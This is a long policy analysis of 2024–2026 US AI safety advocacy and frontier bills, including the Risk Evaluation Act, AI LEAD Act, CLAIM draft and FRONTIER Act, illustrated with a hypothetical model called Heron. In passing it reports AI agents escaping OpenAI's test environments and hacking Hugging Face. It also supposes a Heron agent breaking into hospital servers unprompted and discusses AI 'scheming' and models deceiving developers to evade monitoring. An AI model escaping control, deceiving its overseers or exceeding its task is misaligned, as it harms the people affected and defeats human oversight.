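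Safety groups use coalition letters to show congressional offices who else supports a proposal. In late 2024, twelve organisations signed a letter organised by the Center for AI Policy that asked congressional leaders to pass the AI bills that had cleared committee, according to the Center's *Coalition Urges Congress to Pass Responsible AI Legislation Before Year End*. Congressional staff would probably have paid more attention to a larger letter from October 2024, which the biggest AI companies also signed, but the smaller one better reflects what safety groups and their allies wanted. Safety groups were still using coalition letters in September 2026.

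| Method | Organisation | Reported number | What the number leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff meetings | Center for AI Policy | 406 by May 2025 | How many were repeat visits |
| Briefings on extinction risk | ControlAI | More than 90 congressional offices by March 2026 | Whether a member attended |
| Constituent meetings | PauseAI US | More than 100 by autumn 2025 | How many were with Congress |
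| Demonstrations | Center for AI Policy | 14 university teams at one event | Whether anyone acted on what they saw |
| Coalition letter | Center for AI Policy | 12 organisations | Whether the recipients took any notice |

### Registered lobbying and its limits

Federal law requires organisations that lobby Congress above a certain level to register and report their lobbying spending each quarter. These reports are more reliable than a group's own publicity, but they leave out much of what safety groups do. Legis1, a service that tracks lobbying, put the Center for AI Policy's lobbying spending at $77,591 for the first quarter of 2025. The group's full costs were then about $400,000 a quarter, so the report covered roughly a fifth of them. The rest presumably included much of its research, press work and organising. The group's total lobbying spending is also uncertain, because Legis1 lists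 $483,720 over nine reports on one page and $531,720 over eight on another.

The much larger Americans for Responsible Innovation (2024) reported spending $230,000 in a single filing in October 2024, about three times what the Center for AI Policy reported for early 2025. Legis1 later put the group's disclosed spending at $2.81 million and reported that it had added an outside firm, Neil Hill Global Strategies. The group works on AI's present harms as well as catastrophic risk, so only part of this money went towards frontier legislation. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund has concentrated on national security, especially ways to verify where advanced chips are and more capacity for the bureau that enforces export controls. An office that would never consider licensing may be glad to discuss keeping chips out of China. Newer groups have also registered to lobby, including the Alliance for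 Secure AI Action (2026).

The safety groups are all small compared with the AI companies. Anthropic spent nearly $2 million on lobbying in the second quarter of 2026 alone, according to Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026). That is more than the Center for AI Policy's annual budget. Public Citizen's *Generative Influence* counted more than 3,500 people who lobbied on AI for any client in 2025, a quarter of all federal lobbyists. In ABC News' *The AI industry uses a light lobbying touch to educate Congress*, Max Tegmark, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, compared lobbying Congress to explaining something to a person in the front row of a heavy metal concert. When a reader objected that the number of lobbyists is a poor measure of influence, Green-Lowe agreed that total spending would be better. But he thought the number still mattered because,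 with so many people watching, no strong safety bill could advance unnoticed.

### How the Center for AI Policy ran out of money

In early May 2025 the Center for AI Policy had about $150,000 left and needed at least $133,000 a month. It stopped most of its work in June and laid off most of its staff. It estimated that it would need about $150,000 a month for at least six months, or $900,000, to restart.

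The legal form of such a group makes fundraising harder. American charities can do only limited lobbying, so the Center for AI Policy was a kind of nonprofit that can lobby freely but whose donors get no tax deduction. Many foundations will not give to these organisations. The group also refused money from AI companies. It said that most of its income came from individual donors and that it received seed funding through an organisation sponsored by Jaan Tallinn, a founding engineer of Skype.

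Its support fell by more than half in 2025, and people disagree about why. Green-Lowe thought donors had read too much into a co-founder's departure in 2024 and had no clear criteria for judging advocacy. They told him other groups were more cost-effective but, he complained, "couldn't or wouldn't say" which results they had in mind. The former employee quoted earlier put more of the blame on the group itself, saying that it had hired too quickly, put some people in the wrong jobs and never settled on a direction, and that two founding members had left early as a result.

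One reader of the appeal argued more simply that Green-Lowe had listed eight funders who turned him down, and that when so many informed people decline, a small donor should suspect that they know something. That is a sensible rule of thumb, but the list was weaker evidence than it seemed, because a representative of Manifund, one of the eight, replied that it had not spoken to the group before and would be happy to forward donations. Others suspected that press coverage linking safety advocates to their donors had scared some funders off, or that funders with stakes in AI companies did not want effective regulation. Tallinn, an early investor in Anthropic, is a counterexample to the second theory. The former employee's explanation is the most convincing, because the employee wanted the group to survive and had at first blamed the funders.

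Green-Lowe's larger complaint was that the whole field had too few advocates. He estimated that it had three researchers working on AI governance for every advocate, and argued that the ratio should be reversed. His former colleague thought it was closer to five to one, and guessed that direct advocacy received around $20 million of the $800 million or so spent on AI safety each year, while stressing that both figures were very rough. The usual reply is that failed research only wastes money, while failed advocacy can make AI safety partisan or produce a bad law that Congress never repeals. That risk is a good reason to choose carefully which advocates to fund, but it does not justify having so few.

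The ratio alone proves little, since one good lobbyist can use the work of many researchers. Green-Lowe was more persuasive when he argued that many people propose ideas for governing AI, but very few turn them into bill text that an office could introduce. His group was one of the few that did. After it closed, Green-Lowe and some volunteer experts continued a small part of that work by offering congressional offices free, confidential comments on their drafts.

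## Mandatory evaluation and liability bills, from September 2025

On 29 September 2025, the day California's governor signed the state's frontier law, Josh Hawley introduced an AI bill in the Senate with Richard Blumenthal and joined Dick Durbin, an Illinois Democrat, on another. The first would make developers submit their most powerful models to the Energy Department for testing. The second would let people sue AI companies for harm their products cause. Hawley and Blumenthal's 2023 framework had called for a new body to license models, but neither bill would create one.

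### What the Risk Evaluation Act requires

The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act covers AI systems that took more than 10^26 operations to train. The Energy Secretary could propose a different definition, but Congress would have to pass a resolution approving it. Anyone who designs, owns or substantially modifies such a system for commercial use counts as a covered developer, even if they have only taken steps to begin training it.

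The bill requires these developers to take part in the department's testing programme and hand over the materials it requests, which may include source code, training data, model weights and details of how they trained the system. A developer that does not comply may not give anyone outside the company access to the system. The fine for breaking these rules is at least $1 million a day, with no maximum.

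The department would have 90 days to set up the programme. Its testers would try to defeat a model's safeguards using the methods of skilled attackers. They would also estimate how likely several kinds of incident are, including use of the model as a weapon, threats to critical infrastructure, loss of control and "scheming", in which an AI system deceives the people who run it. The programme improves on the Romney bill of 2024, which barred tests for anything beyond weapons and cyber risks and let developers test their own models.

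Some of the definitions are too loose to be useful. A loss-of-control scenario includes any case in which a system "behaves contrary to its instruction", so a chatbot that writes 300 words when a user asked for 200 would qualify. The list of incidents includes significant erosion of civil liberties, competition and labour markets, which testers could hardly measure by examining a single model.

The Secretary would have to send Congress a plan for permanent oversight within 360 days of enactment and update it every year. The plan would recommend standards, certification procedures and licensing requirements, propose ways to monitor AI hardware, and suggest any new agency or funding the government might need. The programme would also develop options for preventing or managing superintelligence, "including potential nationalization". It would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it.

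### Does it amount to licensing?

The bill sets no safety standard that a model has to meet. If Heron, the imaginary model from earlier sections, helped the testers design a pathogen, its developer would get a report describing the danger. If the developer had cooperated, it could release Heron the next day. Under the Romney bill, an official could have prohibited the release. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* says, roughly correctly, that the new bill would force developers to submit models for testing before they reach the market, but the text doesn't say that the department has to finish its tests before the developer can release the model.

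An Energy Secretary could still delay a release by asking for more material. The bill gives the department no deadline and developers no way to appeal. A company that thought a request for all its training data was excessive would have to comply, postpone the launch or risk a fine of at least $1 million a day. The Secretary could use this power against a company without concluding that its model was unsafe, whereas an official who refuses a licence normally has to give a reason.

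*Review* (2025), on the regulatory blog Chemical Facility Security News, called the bill "a de facto regulatory scheme" that would certainly become an active regulatory effort. The description is fair, but the prediction is less certain, because Congress would still have to enact any licensing system that the Secretary recommended. Congress would at least have some test results by then, an advantage over going straight to licensing. In 2023 Amodei and Russell could not agree on what evidence would show that a model was safe, and a year of compulsory testing might have helped settle the question.

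### Secrecy, capacity and open models

Safety groups had wanted compulsory testing for years, but their public endorsements of this bill are hard to find. Some may have been too busy defending state laws in autumn 2025, or may have disliked a bill that required testing for dangers but gave no one the power to act on the results.

The testing would be classified, which makes sense for research on weapons, but the bill doesn't require the department to publish even a summary of its results. Congress would get the annual plan and the developer its own report, while customers, state regulators and outside researchers might never learn that a model on sale had performed badly in the tests.

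Developers have a different reason to worry about secrecy, because the bill has no rules on how the department must protect the weights and training data it collects, or on whether other agencies may use them. A government store of weights from every leading developer would be a prime target for foreign spies. The Energy Department may be the best place for such a store because it has experience with nuclear secrets, but the bill should still include security rules.

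Chemical Facility Security News also noted that the bill provides no new funding. The Romney bill would have authorised $50 million and special hiring powers for an office with a narrower job. Without extra money, the Energy Department would have to take people off other work within 90 days. The bill also does not account for CAISI's existing tests, and the department and CAISI could compete for the same few experts.

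The bill is less restrictive of open models than the licensing proposals. It treats publishing a model's weights as deployment, but allows it if the developer has taken part in the programme. However, a start-up that retrained somebody else's open model and sold the result could count as a developer that "substantially modifies" a covered system, a phrase the bill leaves undefined. It would then face the same minimum fine as OpenAI. A revenue threshold like the one in the state laws would solve most of this problem.

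Reason's *Josh Hawley and Democrat Allies Target AI* (2025) argued more broadly that both of Hawley's bills would set back American AI and the economy. That claim is harder to judge for the evaluation bill, because the burden on developers would depend almost entirely on how much the department asked for and how quickly it worked.

### The push for a vote

Hawley and Blumenthal wrote to congressional leaders in September 2026 to ask for a vote. They argued that "industry-led evaluations are not enough" and that recent hacking by swarms of AI agents had removed any doubt about the danger (Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*).

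The bill's text had apparently not changed since its introduction. In June 2026 the bill tracker Legisletter showed no action since the Senate sent the bill to Ted Cruz's Commerce Committee, and the September report on the letter linked to the original version. The sponsors were therefore asking for a vote on a bill that still had the loose definitions and no budget.

The swarms were a good argument for federal testing, but this bill would have done less about them than the letter implied. The agents that attacked Hugging Face had escaped from OpenAI's tests, and a bar on deployment doesn't stop a company from running a model internally. The Energy Department could have asked to examine the model earlier, because a developer's duties begin around the start of training. But the bill doesn't require the department to test models before companies use them internally, or require companies to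 report incidents.

House Speaker Mike Johnson signalled that the House would not act on AI before a recess that lasted until after the November election. He said Congress should "not smother American innovation" with burdensome rules. Trump dismissed fears of an AI takeover as a hoax.

### The AI LEAD Act

Durbin and Hawley's bill relies on lawsuits instead of tests. Its official summary, the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Aligning Incentives for Leadership, Excellence, and Advancement in Development (AI LEAD) Act*, argues that companies often prefer a quick launch to a safe design, and cites several teenagers' deaths that chatbots had contributed to. Making companies pay for such harm should give them more reason to prevent it.

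Courts had already started to treat some AI systems as products. In *Garcia v. Character.AI*, a case about a boy's suicide, a court allowed a product liability claim against a chatbot's developer to proceed, according to the UIC Law Library's *AI as a Product*. The bill would settle nationwide whether AI systems are products. It defines an AI system so broadly that it would cover a spam filter as well as Heron, and it sets no minimum size for developers.

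Under the U.S. Senate's *AI LEAD Act*, a developer could be liable on any of four grounds:

- It did not take reasonable care in designing the product.
- It did not take reasonable care to give adequate instructions or warnings.
- It made a specific promise about the product that turned out to be false.
- It supplied a product that was defective and unreasonably dangerous. This is strict liability, so the developer would have to pay even if it had taken every possible precaution.

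In each case the claimant must also show that the failure caused the harm, which can be physical, financial, reputational or psychological.

The US Attorney General, state attorneys general and individuals, alone or as a class, could sue in federal court. They would have four years from when they discovered, or should have discovered, the harm and its cause. *New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability Standards for AI Systems*, a summary by the law firm Barnes & Thornburg, pointed out that the bill would also apply to harm that happened before it became law, which may be unfair to developers who could not have known the rules.

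Companies may not be able to sue under the bill. It has a heading about harm to "business or consumer" and defines a claimant to include corporations, but the section that creates the right to sue doesn't list corporations. This looks like a drafting mistake.

The bill gives developers several defences. A developer need not warn of a danger that is obvious to an ordinary user, although the bill presumes that dangers are not obvious to children. Following a safety regulation counts in the developer's favour but doesn't guarantee that it will win. A developer is also not strictly liable if someone else's substantial modification was the only cause of the harm, but this applies only to changes the developer had not authorised or could not reasonably have anticipated. It may not help companies that publish their models' weights, since they can expect some users to remove the safeguards.

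The bill would set a federal floor, overriding state law only where the two conflict. This is nearly the opposite of the limits on state liability laws that the White House asked for in March 2026. Developers could not use contracts or terms of service to waive people's rights under the bill.

The best-documented supporters of the AI LEAD Act are consumer and child safety advocates, not groups that work on catastrophic risk. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Durbin, Hawley Introduce Bill Allowing Victims to Sue AI Companies* quotes the Social Media Victims Law Center and the head of the American Association for Justice, which represents trial lawyers. Trial lawyers would gain business from the bill, but that doesn't make their argument wrong. In August 2026, PolicyRisk's tracker entry *AI LEAD Act* still listed the bill only as introduced.

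### Trahan's draft of October 2026

Liability had become much more popular in Washington by then, partly because the Trump administration saw it as an alternative to regulation. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress in September 2026 that the best guarantee of safety was that "the creators are liable for what they build and generate". *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that Bessent and David Sacks thought existing law would work better than new rules.

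That confidence seems misplaced. The main federal hacking law requires proof of intent, and intent is hard to prove when an AI agent (a system that carries out tasks on its own) breaks into a computer that nobody told it to attack. Gabriel Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, warned that an agent could do something that would be a crime for a person, "and yet no one could be liable under current law". Courts also have few precedents for dividing responsibility between the company that built a model and the business that used it (Eastland, 2026, *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*).

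Representative Lori Trahan tried to fill this gap on 7 October 2026 with a discussion draft called the Clear Liability for Artificial Intelligence Misconduct (CLAIM) Act. Wu (2026), in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*, reported that the draft would make it easier for third parties to sue developers over harm caused by the developers' agents. According to Stanciuc, developers would be responsible even if they had taken reasonable care. The draft is therefore narrower than the AI LEAD Act, which covers nearly all AI software, but it starts from that bill's strictest part.

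Hawley had also turned his attention to AI agents. He and Chris Murphy, a Connecticut Democrat, proposed making developers liable if they failed to put reasonable limits on their models' hacking abilities. Their bill would give developers that had set such limits a defence that Trahan's would not. Hashim and Irwin predicted that no Democratic proposal from that autumn, including Trahan's, would pass in 2026.

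### A patient sues Heron's developer

Suppose a criminal uses Heron to find a flaw in a hospital's computers and write software that locks them. Surgeons have to postpone an urgent operation, and the delay leaves the patient permanently disabled, with $5 million in losses. The police never find the criminal, so the patient sues Heron's developer.

The patient first needs evidence that the criminal used Heron at all. The developer probably has the only useful records, and would have none if the criminal had downloaded an open model. What else the patient has to prove depends on the claim:

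| Claim | What the patient must prove | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Careless design, AI LEAD Act | The developer could have foreseen such attacks and used a reasonable safer design, and its failure to do so caused the injury | Finding out how Heron's safeguards worked |
| Inadequate warning, AI LEAD Act | The developer knew or should have known of the risk, and a reasonable warning would have prevented the injury | A warning would not have stopped the criminal |
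| Broken promise, AI LEAD Act | The developer promised, for example, that Heron would refuse to help with attacks, and the injury resulted when it did help | Developers rarely promise that safeguards will always work |
| Defective product, AI LEAD Act | Heron was defective and unreasonably dangerous when people used or misused it in a foreseeable way, and the defect caused the injury | Deciding whether an ability to hack is a defect |
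| Trahan's draft | Heron's conduct as an agent caused the injury, whether or not the developer was careless | Deciding whether the agent or the criminal caused the harm |

The claim for careless design could be quite strong. If other developers cheaply screened out requests to write such software and Heron's developer did not, the patient could point to their screening as the safer design. The patient would not need this evidence if the design was "manifestly unreasonable", but the bill doesn't define that term. The developer would reply that the criminal caused the injury, and courts sometimes accept this argument when a third party's crime comes between the carelessness and the harm. The patient would have a better answer under the defective product claim, because the bill expressly covers foreseeable misuse.

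Now suppose there was no criminal. A delivery company told a Heron agent to find cheap computing time, and the agent broke into the hospital's servers by itself. Trahan's draft is meant for this kind of case. The patient would not have to show what the developer should have done differently, which is a considerable advantage because even the developer may not know why the agent broke in.

The AI LEAD Act would also help somewhat. It treats unexpected behaviour as part of a product's design, and lets a court infer a defect from the kind of accident that defects ordinarily cause. But courts have seen few accidents involving AI agents, so they would have little basis for deciding which kinds defects ordinarily cause.

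### Damage larger than the company

Arnold, a lawyer then at the Legal Priorities Project, told one of Schumer's forums in 2023 that liability was "a critical tool" for AI risks, but that existing law would do too little to deter criminal misuse and might leave victims without compensation. Arnold (2023) also warned that courts might respond slowly, because they can rule only on cases brought to them. These are reasonable arguments for new legislation, but even a perfectly drafted liability law has trouble with catastrophes, because the damages could exceed what the company is able to pay.

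Suppose Heron's developer is worth $500 billion, and Heron has a one in 1,000 chance of causing $10 trillion of damage. The expected damage is $10 billion, so a $2 billion safeguard that removes the risk is worth buying. But the developer can lose at most $500 billion, so its expected loss from lawsuits is only $500 million. If it thinks only about money, it won't spend four times that amount on the safeguard. Raising the damages a court can award doesn't help, because the company would already be bankrupt.

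Liability could still reduce catastrophic risk indirectly. A company that expects to pay for many small accidents has good reason to install safeguards, and those that stop Heron from attacking one hospital may also stop it from attacking a power grid. This works better for hacking, where small accidents are likely to come first, than for an engineered pandemic or a model that escapes human control, where the first serious accident might be the catastrophe.

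The AI LEAD Act has a rule for insolvent developers, but it is designed for ordinary accidents. It lets an injured person sue the business that used the model, and that business can then try to recover the money from the developer. After a catastrophe, the developer would have no money left, and most of its customers would have much less than the developer had before.

In July 2026, the Future of Life Institute wrote a model bill for state legislatures, the *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* (Tsalidis, 2026). The bill would impose strict liability on frontier developers by treating their work as an ultra-hazardous activity, as courts often treat blasting with explosives. Its findings state that a large enough disaster would exceed what any victim, business user or intermediary could absorb or insure. That is a good reason to make the developer pay first, but a disaster could also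 exceed the developer's means.

Compulsory insurance might help, because an insurer would inspect a developer's safeguards and charge more for dangerous models. The Center for AI Policy's 2024 bill would have let officials require it for a permit. But insurers also have limited funds, and would probably refuse to cover losses of $10 trillion. Some legal scholars have proposed that courts instead award very large punitive damages for accidents that could easily have become catastrophes, so that a developer pays for the risk while it still has money. The AI LEAD Act's list of remedies doesn't mention punitive damages.

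## The House frontier bills of 2026

Before her liability draft, Lori Trahan spent months negotiating a much larger AI bill with Jay Obernolte. Obernolte had supported the 2025 moratorium on state AI laws and had long wanted a Democratic partner for a bill that preempted them. According to Bullock, Trahan wrote that she joined him because of Anthropic's Mythos model.

### From Mythos to the Fable order

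Anthropic announced its Mythos model in April 2026. The model's hacking abilities alarmed the Trump administration, which had spent months dismissing worries about AI and national security. In early June, Trump signed an executive order creating a voluntary programme, led by the National Security Agency, to test frontier models' offensive hacking abilities before release.

A voluntary programme gives officials no orderly way to stop a release that worries them. On 12 June the administration improvised, using export control powers to forbid Anthropic to let foreign nationals use Fable 5, a model in the same class as Mythos. American Action Forum's *Breaking Down the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act* explained that Anthropic cut off all its users to avoid the risk of breaking the order. Bullock called the administration's action "a de facto licensing regime", and pointed out that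 it rested on powers not designed for AI and gave the company no due process. He left open whether the security flaw behind the order was serious enough to justify it.

The Fable order came eight days after Obernolte and Trahan published their first draft, so it can't have prompted that draft, though it may have influenced the bill they introduced in July. The Illinois legislature's approval of its frontier bill more likely influenced the draft's timing. IAPP's *A View from DC* said it was probably no coincidence that the federal draft came so soon after that approval.

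### The Great American AI Act

The discussion draft of 4 June ran to 269 pages and 45 sections. Many sections covered subjects unrelated to catastrophic risk, such as AI lessons in schools, labour market data and computing resources for researchers. Two more Republicans, Scott Franklin and Erin Houchin, and two more Democrats, Scott Peters and Suhas Subramanyam, joined the release, according to *Obernolte, Trahan release a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act* (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, 2026).

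The frontier provisions were based on the state laws and, like them, distinguished frontier developers from large ones. The rules on safety frameworks, model reports and critical safety incidents resembled California's and in places copied them almost word for word. But the draft also let the Commerce Department regulate the "form, manner, and minimum quality" of the documents. Commerce could therefore have set a standard that xAI's framework did not meet, whereas California can do little about a framework that thin.

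The federal draft went further than Illinois law on audits. Illinois requires an auditor to check whether a company has complied with the law, and lets the company choose and pay that auditor. Bullock expected auditors there to compete to cause their customers the least trouble. Under the federal draft, evaluators called independent verification organisations would need a licence that the government could revoke. They would have to follow rules on conflicts of interest and disclose their funding sources. They would also judge whether a developer's safeguards were good enough, which is harder than checking whether it had kept its own promises.

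CAISI would run all this. The draft established it in law, moved it out of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, which doesn't regulate, and authorised $100 million a year, ten times the amount in the 2024 House bill. Unlike that bill, the draft changed CAISI from a tester into a regulator, which might have led some companies to tell it less.

In return, for three years, states would be unable to enforce any law "specifically regulating the development" of an AI model. Development covered everything a developer did before deployment, including setting training objectives, training or fine-tuning the model and deciding whether it was safe enough to release. The draft exempted generally applicable laws and, less clearly, "post-deployment activities".

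Few people were happy with the bargain. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026) found opposition from industry, civil society and labour groups. Roll Call reported that one safety group thought the plan did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. The House Democrats' commission on AI said the draft "does not meet the enormity of the moment". Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026) noted that the White House had been sceptical of strict requirements on companies, so the draft risked its opposition too. ArentFox Schiff's *House GAAIA Discussion Draft Proposes Federal AI Governance Framework* reported that many observers did not expect the draft to get out of committee.

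Some people worried about AI risk did admire the draft. *The Best AI Bill Congress Hasn't Introduced Yet*, a post on the forum LessWrong, called it the best-drafted federal AI bill so far, after a week-long review of every page with Fable's help.

### Bullock's objection to the preemption clause

Bullock agreed that the draft was the best federal framework for frontier AI anyone had proposed. He was impatient with the Democratic commission, and asked which bill was adequate if this one wasn't. But he thought passing the draft as written would do more harm than good, because the preemption clause was too broad.

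His case depends on the words "specifically regulating". No existing preemption law uses them, so courts would have no direct precedent. Some federal laws broadly displace any state law "relating to" a subject, while the federal law on junk email displaces only state laws that "expressly" regulate the subject. Bullock placed the draft between these, and expected courts to ask what a state law did in practice. In *National Meat Association v. Harris*, California had banned the sale of certain pork on animal welfare grounds. The Supreme Court held that the ban in effect regulated how slaughterhouses operated, which federal law barred states from doing. Similarly, a state law on selling chatbots might fail if companies could obey it only by changing how they trained their models.

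The preemption clause in the meat case was broader, as Bullock acknowledged, which weakens the comparison. A court would also try to give the word "specifically" some meaning. If a state requires chatbot operators to respond in a certain way when a child mentions suicide, an operator can often comply by adding a separate filter, without retraining the model, so the law affects development at most indirectly. Bullock said only that the draft might displace child safety laws of this kind.

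His main conclusion still holds without the pork case. Texas forbids anyone to develop an AI system with the intention of producing child sexual abuse material. That law explicitly regulates development, so the draft would displace it even on a narrow reading. The Texas example shows that the draft would affect more than the three frontier laws, contrary to what some commentators had suggested. Your AI Reference's *Congress unveils 269-page Great American AI Act* (2026), from a minor news site, adds that a document from Trahan's office identified a California law on disclosing training data and part of another on watermarks, apparently as laws the draft would affect. If so, the sponsors didn't think the clause was limited to catastrophic risk either.

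The clause might also have missed some of its intended targets. The frontier laws make developers report incidents involving models already on the market. A state could have argued that such reporting was a post-deployment activity and kept its own deadline, so developers would still have had to report twice.

Bullock cared most about laws the states had not yet written. He feared that Congress would lock in the rules of 2026 indefinitely while models became more dangerous. The clause expired after three years, so "indefinitely" is too strong, although Congress could have extended it. Three years is still a long time in this field, roughly the time between GPT-4 and Mythos.

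This argument is in some tension with Bullock's case for building federal expertise before a crisis. If a crisis could come within two years, an early start on a competent federal office might be worth more than state laws that may never pass, though the office's competence would depend partly on Lutnick. Bullock's answer was to narrow the clause, which the sponsors could still do because they had published the draft for comment.

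### What the FRONTIER Act kept and changed

On 23 July the same six members introduced the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925. They kept the frontier rules and the licensed evaluators and left out the sections on schools, research and jobs. *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, 2026) described a "uniform national standard" for transparency, auditing and reporting of catastrophic risk. These are the three subjects in the one-to-one trade that Bullock had said most of the AI safety community could accept. The sponsors' description gives no obvious reason why the bill would preempt the Texas law.

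In arguing for the bill, Houchin cited an accident at OpenAI that week, in which one of the country's most advanced AI systems had broken out of the company's testing environment. Subramanyam called the situation "a four-alarm fire" and said the bill was imperfect, but he wanted something that could pass in the current Congress.

A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would enforce the rules, in place of CAISI. The Commerce Secretary would appoint this official, and the clause that creates the post doesn't mention Senate confirmation. The bill's text, which Trahan's office published, sorts developers into three tiers, each with the duties of the tiers below it:

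- **Frontier developers** have trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations. They publish a report on each new model and tell the government about critical safety incidents.
- **Large frontier developers** also had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development over the previous three years. They publish and follow a safety framework, register with the government and hire an outside auditor every year.
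- **Very large frontier developers** had more than $5 billion in revenue and spent at least $10 billion over the same period. A licensed evaluator assesses them continuously.

The spending test improves on the state laws, which would miss a company that spends billions on training while its revenue is under $500 million a year. But the bill still requires some revenue, so a laboratory that raised $20 billion to build superintelligence and sold nothing in the meantime would not need a safety framework or an evaluator.

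The Under Secretary could raise the thresholds but not lower them. This is a strange choice, because the computing power needed for a given level of ability keeps falling. If a developer built a model as capable as Mythos with 5 × 10^25 operations, none of the duties would apply to that model unless Congress amended the law.

The definition of an incident is better than California's. A developer must report a loss of control, as well as the theft of a frontier model's weights even if nobody has been hurt. It must also report a model that deceives it to evade monitoring, if the deception materially increases catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to provoke it. OpenAI would probably have had to report the July escape as a loss of control.

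### One developer's year

Heron's developer, let us say, is in the top tier, and the law is fully in force.

In January the company renews its disclosure statement, which lists its owners, offices and contact people, and pays a fee. If it doesn't, it owes $10,000 a day. It also reviews its safety framework and has 30 days to publish its reasons for any significant change. Then an outside auditor checks whether the company followed the framework during the past year. The auditor can't have a financial interest in the company, and its fee can't depend on the result. Within 30 days of receiving the audit, the company posts a summary and a redacted copy online.

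The company releases Heron in April. On or before the release date, it publishes a report on what the model is for, how the company assessed the catastrophic risks and what it found. No official has to approve the release. In June the company lets customers fine-tune Heron for the first time, which may count as a substantial modification and require another report.

Every three months the company sends the Under Secretary a confidential summary of the risks from models it uses internally. In August it discovers that an intruder has copied Heron's weights, and it has 72 hours to tell the Under Secretary. If the theft puts lives at immediate risk, the company has 24 hours to tell a law enforcement agency.

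The licensed evaluator works throughout the year and reports at least once every six months. It can see unredacted documents, examine systems and interview staff. It sends each report to the company and the Under Secretary at the same time, so the company can't hide unfavorable findings from the Under Secretary.

None of this would greatly burden a company of that size, but the fines could. The maximum is $1 million per violation per day, so a violation lasting a year could cost $365 million, more than a fifth of the average annual revenue of the smallest company in the top tier. California's maximum is $1 million. State attorneys general who have signed up to receive the reports can also sue, but a federal suit over the same violation puts theirs on hold.

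Under the bill, developers would have a year from enactment to publish their frameworks. Their duty to hire a licensed evaluator would begin a year after Commerce licensed the first one able to take on a client, and would never begin if Commerce licensed nobody. If Congress passed the bill on 1 January 2027 and Commerce issued that licence at the end of the year, the first report might not arrive until the middle of 2029.

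### The evaluator reports a problem

On 1 September the evaluator reports that Heron's safeguards are inadequate because they miss most requests for software that can lock up a hospital's computers. The evaluator recommends a better screening system.

The developer has until 15 September to tell the evaluator what it has done or plans to do. The developer replies that it will screen new customers but not existing ones. On 22 September the evaluator issues an opinion that this is not enough. By 1 October the developer must send that opinion to the Under Secretary with a summary of the findings, and publish a redacted copy of the original report.

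The developer has now done everything the evaluation section plainly requires. It can be fined for refusing to hire an evaluator, withholding records, missing a deadline or misrepresenting its plans, but the section contains no clear duty to carry out the recommendation. Bullock had noticed this gap in the June draft, and Trahan's office had indicated it might close it. The July bill requires the Under Secretary to write rules on "circumstances mandating corrective action". That might be enough to close the gap, but the phrase appears among the rules for licensing evaluators, so a court could decide it refers to the evaluators' own failings.

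The developer would still be under some pressure. It has to follow its own framework, and the Attorney General can sue if it doesn't. The published findings would worry customers. They would also help the patient in the hospital case from the previous section, who would need to show that a reasonable company would have used better screening.

An evaluator loses its licence if a model it has verified turns out to lack acceptable safeguards, unless it had found the problem and recommended an adequate solution. This is probably the cleverest part of the bill, because it gives evaluators a reason to be strict. It may not be enough, since the developer still chooses the evaluator and can look for a more lenient one next time. The bill also protects licensed evaluators from almost all lawsuits over a catastrophe.

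A more basic weakness is the standard evaluators apply. A developer's safeguards are acceptable if the model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Say Heron would bring $500 billion in benefits and has a one in 100 chance of causing $10 trillion in damage. The expected damage is $100 billion, so Heron passes, even if a $1 billion safeguard would remove the danger. Under ordinary negligence law, a company would be expected to buy that safeguard. Evaluators would also have to estimate both the benefits and the risk, and developers usually claim large benefits for their models.

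### The emergency power

If the evaluator concludes that Heron's safeguards are so poor that they pose an imminent catastrophic risk, it must refer the case to the Commerce Secretary within 72 hours. The Secretary can then suspend or restrict the model's development, release or internal use, and the order takes effect as soon as the developer receives it. Bullock's list of the main catastrophic risk provisions in the June draft doesn't include such a power.

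This would be a much better tool than the one the government used on Fable 5. The Secretary has to identify the danger, give at least a preliminary basis for the order and state the conditions for lifting it. The order can apply to particular users or uses, so officials worried about hacking don't have to take a model away from everyone. It can also cover models that the developer uses only internally, which Hawley and Blumenthal's bar on deployment could not.

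It is less clear how often the Secretary could use the power. The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as a "present or impending catastrophic risk", and a catastrophic risk is itself only a chance of disaster. Under a literal reading, a model could pose a present risk of a disaster that might happen in five years. A court would probably require more urgency, since the bill uses the word "imminent". But the definition is loose enough that an aggressive Secretary could try to act on a distant risk, and a developer could delay the order in court.

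### The bill's supporters and the committees

The July bill won some praise. In *The FRONTIER Act Is Congress's Best*, King, a research fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, called it the most promising proposal to date for governing frontier risks. King liked that it left technical standards to evaluators, who could update them faster than Congress. Fathom, a nonprofit that had championed licensed evaluators for years, also welcomed the bill and wanted to keep refining it. When a draft bill by Anthropic leaked in October, Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, compared it with the FRONTIER Act and found it much weaker.

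In early September, LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) showed no action on the bill since the Speaker sent it to the Energy and Commerce Committee and the Science Committee on the day it was introduced. Eleven other or related AI measures cleared committee over the summer, but *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported on 17 September that none had reached the House floor.

### Trahan's revision of 19 November

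Trahan published a revised FRONTIER Act on 19 November with three large changes. States could keep or pass stricter laws, so the bill set a federal minimum instead of a uniform national standard. A new office in the Commerce Department would oversee developers. The government could also issue corrective orders, which would deal with the gap in Heron's case. After the evaluator's second negative opinion, officials could order the developer to fix its screening without first finding that a catastrophe was imminent.

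Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, still considered the revision the least prescriptive of the serious frontier bills then in circulation, because it set no binding federal safety standards. Its evaluators would have more authority, but would still have to decide for themselves how safe a model should be.

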